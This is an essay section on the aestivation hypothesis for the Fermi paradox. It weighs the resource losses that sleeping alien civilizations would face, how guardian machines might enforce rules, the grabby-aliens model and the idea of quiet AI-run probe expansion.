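Starlight wastes less than it appears to, because fusion turns very little of a star's mass into energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun radiates away about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, Sandberg put the loss at about 0.5%. The two figures are compatible, because the Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen, while many generations of stars will use up most of the available hydrogen. Sandberg and colleagues expect hydrogen to fall from roughly 75% of ordinary matter today to about 20% over a trillion years. Fusion converts 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, so the total loss comes to about 0.4% of the mass of ordinary matter.

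This answer works only for a civilization that can turn matter completely into energy. If fusion were the best it could do, the stars would be burning most of its fuel. Sandberg and his coauthors accept that if the loss were large, the civilization would have good reason to put the stars out or to surround them with Dyson shells, which are collectors that catch a star's light. Astronomers would have noticed if either had been done on a large scale.

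Even a 0.07% loss may be worth preventing, since the paper's test is whether preventing a loss would take more resources than the loss itself. A Sun-like star radiates away 1.35 × 10²⁷ kilograms over its life, about 4,000 times the mass of Mercury, and Sandberg thinks that dismantling Mercury would provide enough collectors to power probes to every reachable galaxy. The civilization would also have to maintain the collectors and store the energy, and the paper doesn't estimate the resources needed for that.

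About 2.5% of the mass that goes into new stars also ends up in black holes. To prevent this, a civilization could add dust to gas clouds so that they cool quickly and break up into smaller stars. In a galaxy that forms one Sun's worth of stars a year, this would take about three Earth masses of dust a year, and we would see a shortage of hot blue-white stars. Sandberg said in the interview that it may not be worth the trouble, because few such stars will form after the next few tens of billions of years.

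Large galaxies probably lose less than 4% of their gas in winds. A graphene balloon around a galaxy the size of the Milky Way would have a mass of 1.8 million Suns and save only about ten times that mass in gas.

Collisions between galaxies are harder to dismiss. To avoid one, a civilization would have to change a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometers a second, by expelling mass like a rocket. Dark matter makes up more than 95% of the galaxy's mass and has to move too, so expelling stars would use up practically all of them. Using light as the exhaust would take less mass. The paper's figure for this is 3.5% of the galaxy's mass, which is most of its ordinary matter, but that looks like a mistake. For 300 kilometers a second, the rocket equation gives 0.1%, or about 2% of the ordinary matter. A civilization might well accept that loss, but it couldn't hide the exhaust, which would shine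 as brightly as 15 trillion Suns if the maneuver took a billion years.

The expansion of the universe takes away far more. In 100 to 120 billion years, long before a trillion-year wait is over, it will have carried typical galaxy clusters out of one another's reach. A civilization that wanted to keep matter together would have to start gathering it early. In the paper's model, one that expanded at the speed of light could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, or perhaps a hundredth of that if it couldn't use gas and dark matter as fuel. This gain would multiply the gain from waiting, so a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would have good reason to do both. Moving galaxies would release enormous amounts of radiation, but astronomers have seen no such radiation.

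Sandberg and Ćirković (2017) offer three interpretations of this in *The Aestivation hypothesis: popular outline and FAQ*. Sleeping aliens may not exist, they may be content with modest stores, or they may want to spread widely without caring whether their settlements stay in contact. A civilization that wanted only happy minds could let its clusters drift apart, but one that wanted the deepest possible philosophy would need its thinkers to keep talking. A civilization content with modest stores would also have less reason to wait for a 10³⁰-fold gain, which weakens the second interpretation.

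One of the aestivation paper's authors seems to have found its answer unconvincing. In a post presenting the paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the writer accepts the physics but calls the conclusions "likely wrong", because sleeping civilizations would still want to round up stray stars and collect cosmic dust. Readers there addressed the writer as a co-author, though nothing suggests that the other two authors agreed.

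A companion post by a co-author, *Hidden universal expansion*, repeats the objection and suggests a reason to hide temporarily. A young civilization that saw an expanding one coming might have a hundred years to build ships and flee. The expanding civilization might therefore put off any visible engineering until it had surrounded the young one. This could explain a delay of years or decades, but the aestivation hypothesis needs billions of years of invisibility.

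### Who guards the stores?

A sleeping civilization would also have to protect its stores from rivals. Sandberg told Wiblin that the bunker where the aliens sleep should be very well hidden, but that they would leave caretakers outside. He compared an unattended galaxy to a neglected kitchen, where "eventually things evolve in the sink." The caretakers would be automatic and would have to last an extremely long time. The paper's solution is to keep backup copies. If the number of copies grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time, the system has some chance, in theory, of lasting forever.

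Sandberg expects the guardians to forbid anything that greatly reduces the far future's resources, such as blowing up stars or sending out self-replicating probes. He imagined "space police" who would turn up and explain the rules, but added that the response might instead be a large asteroid. Launching a self-replicating probe would therefore test the hypothesis. If nothing stopped it, he said, we could be fairly certain that nobody was overseeing us. Sandberg and Ćirković also propose this test, which they note may be "rather dangerous".

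Humanity hasn't yet done any of these things, so we can infer little from the lack of interference so far. But guardians would probably need to be close by. Machines at the nearest star would not see a launch until four years later, and would then have to catch the probe, so our solar system is a reasonable place to look. Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests searching for alien artifacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in the Trojan regions, where small bodies share a planet's orbit. A dormant machine would be strong evidence that somebody had been here, but it might not be a guardian. A thorough search that found nothing would be only weak evidence against guardians, because small inactive objects are easy to miss.

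The aestivation paper recommends looking further away, for galaxies that lose less matter than they should or clusters more massive than standard cosmology predicts. In the G-HAT survey, astronomers looked for galaxies that give off unusual amounts of infrared waste heat, as they would if a civilization were using most of their starlight, and found no obvious cases. This is evidence against civilizations that run on starlight, but the survey would not detect a civilization that slept and left its stars alone.

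It is less clear why guardians would stop other civilizations from doing anything visible. A young civilization that built a Dyson shell would take only light that the sleepers were wasting. We might see such shells if the guardians allowed them, and forbidding them would mean defending light that the guardians' makers hadn't thought worth collecting. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why sleepers who could ignore the loss of starlight would object to an impatient neighbor. The best reply is probably that a civilization able to enclose its star may soon start using up matter as well, and would be easier to stop early.

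### One exception is enough

In an essay for Paul Gilster's site Centauri Dreams, Dave Moore objects to any answer to the Fermi paradox that relies on how aliens behave. He argues that aliens should be very diverse, and that a single civilization with an urge to expand could cross the galaxy in tens of millions of years. The same issue came up for the Great Filter in Godier's 2019 debate with Fraser Cain, because a filter has to work every time.

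Sandberg and colleagues concede that "it only takes one unusual civilization" to break the explanation. They reply that civilizations need not agree if one can enforce the rules. We may live inside the territory of an old civilization whose guardians stop everybody else from expanding. If the territory is large enough, it would look to us as if every civilization in the universe had made the same choice.

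By the paper's figures, a civilization travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach matter that is now about 13 billion light-years away. That region is only about 2% of the observable universe by volume, but it includes the galaxies that astronomers can study most closely. Beyond it, we see galaxies as they were many billions of years ago, when fewer civilizations would have had time to develop. One early civilization could therefore account for most of the silence.

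The civilization would still have to make its own members follow the plan. A message takes 326 million years to cross the paper's supercluster, so nobody could settle a dispute by consulting a central authority. The paper suggests that decisions made before launch could remain binding. Sandberg said in the interview that error-correcting codes could make it very unlikely that a probe's program would change even once in the history of the universe, but that settlers' cultures do change. The plan therefore looks more credible for machines with fixed instructions than for colonies of living beings.

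Neighbors are another difficulty. According to the paper, if we are inside one aestivating civilization, there are probably others, since intelligence can't then be extremely rare. Two mature civilizations that met would be about equally strong. Each might deter invasion by threatening to destroy its own resources, leaving the invader nothing to gain. The paper acknowledges that this fails if the invader wants to deprive the other side of resources, for instance because it expects them to be used to create suffering.

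Enforcement is a better answer than universal agreement, but it works only if an aestivating civilization claimed our region before any that wanted to use the resources immediately, and let us evolve. Another LessWrong commenter proposed that the first civilization might be generous enough to set aside perhaps a trillionth of its resources for latecomers. It would let them flourish at home and stop only their attempts to spread.

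### Loud aliens and quiet ones

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start with the civilizations that would be easiest to see, Hanson's grabby aliens. In their model, these civilizations all expand at the same speed and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. The model's three parameters are how often such civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and how many hard steps evolution must pass to produce them.

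A hard step is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses six steps as its middle estimate, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilizations should therefore appear late, around small stars that can last for trillions of years, and humanity looks surprisingly early. The paper's explanation is that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, after which nobody can evolve in empty space as we did.

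"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand at close to the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after the first light from their expansion reached us.

The model also limits how common quiet civilizations can be, if loud ones develop from them. The more often quiet civilizations turn loud, the fewer quiet ones there can be for each loud one. We can expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 turn loud. We can expect one to be active there now only if fewer than about 1 in 10 million do. These calculations assume that a quiet civilization lasts a million years on average. A sleeping one could last for billions,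 which would relax the second limit but not the first, because the first covers every civilization the galaxy has ever had.

Aestivating civilizations don't fit neatly into the loud or quiet group, because they expand like loud aliens but look like quiet ones. The model assumes that quiet civilizations don't get in the way of loud ones, but guardians would. It also assumes that anybody born inside alien territory could tell they were. The model's limits on quiet civilizations therefore don't rule out a sleeping empire that began in another galaxy, but they make it hard to suppose both that sleepers are common and that almost none of their kind ever turned loud.

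Hanson and colleagues also consider that alien territory might look only subtly different. Its borders might then appear as long circular arcs across the sky. If an aestivating civilization suppressed heavy stars throughout its territory, astronomers might find such an arc where blue-white stars became scarcer.

### Could a civilization spread quietly?

Ivliev, writing in June 2026, questions the assumption that expansion must be conspicuous. His "quiet expansion filter" concerns civilizations whose AI can run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. Their probes could carry archives, instruments and manufacturing equipment. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. Launching one probe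 a year for 10,000 years would supply one for each of the roughly 10,000 target systems he counts within 100 light-years. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years.

Backups on this scale take so few resources that they make sense for any civilization that values its survival highly and sees some risk of disaster at home. Ivliev expects the probes to hibernate for long periods, use little power and rarely communicate. If he is right, a civilization could occupy a galaxy without producing the waste heat that surveys look for, which supports the claim that dormant civilizations could be invisible.

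The probes take so few resources that a single old civilization within range should have left some in or near our solar system, but nobody has found any. Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation is that no such civilization arose close enough to reach us, rather than that the galaxy is full of hidden machines. The same argument applies to a sleeping civilization, which would have even more reason to leave machines here because it would have stores to guard.
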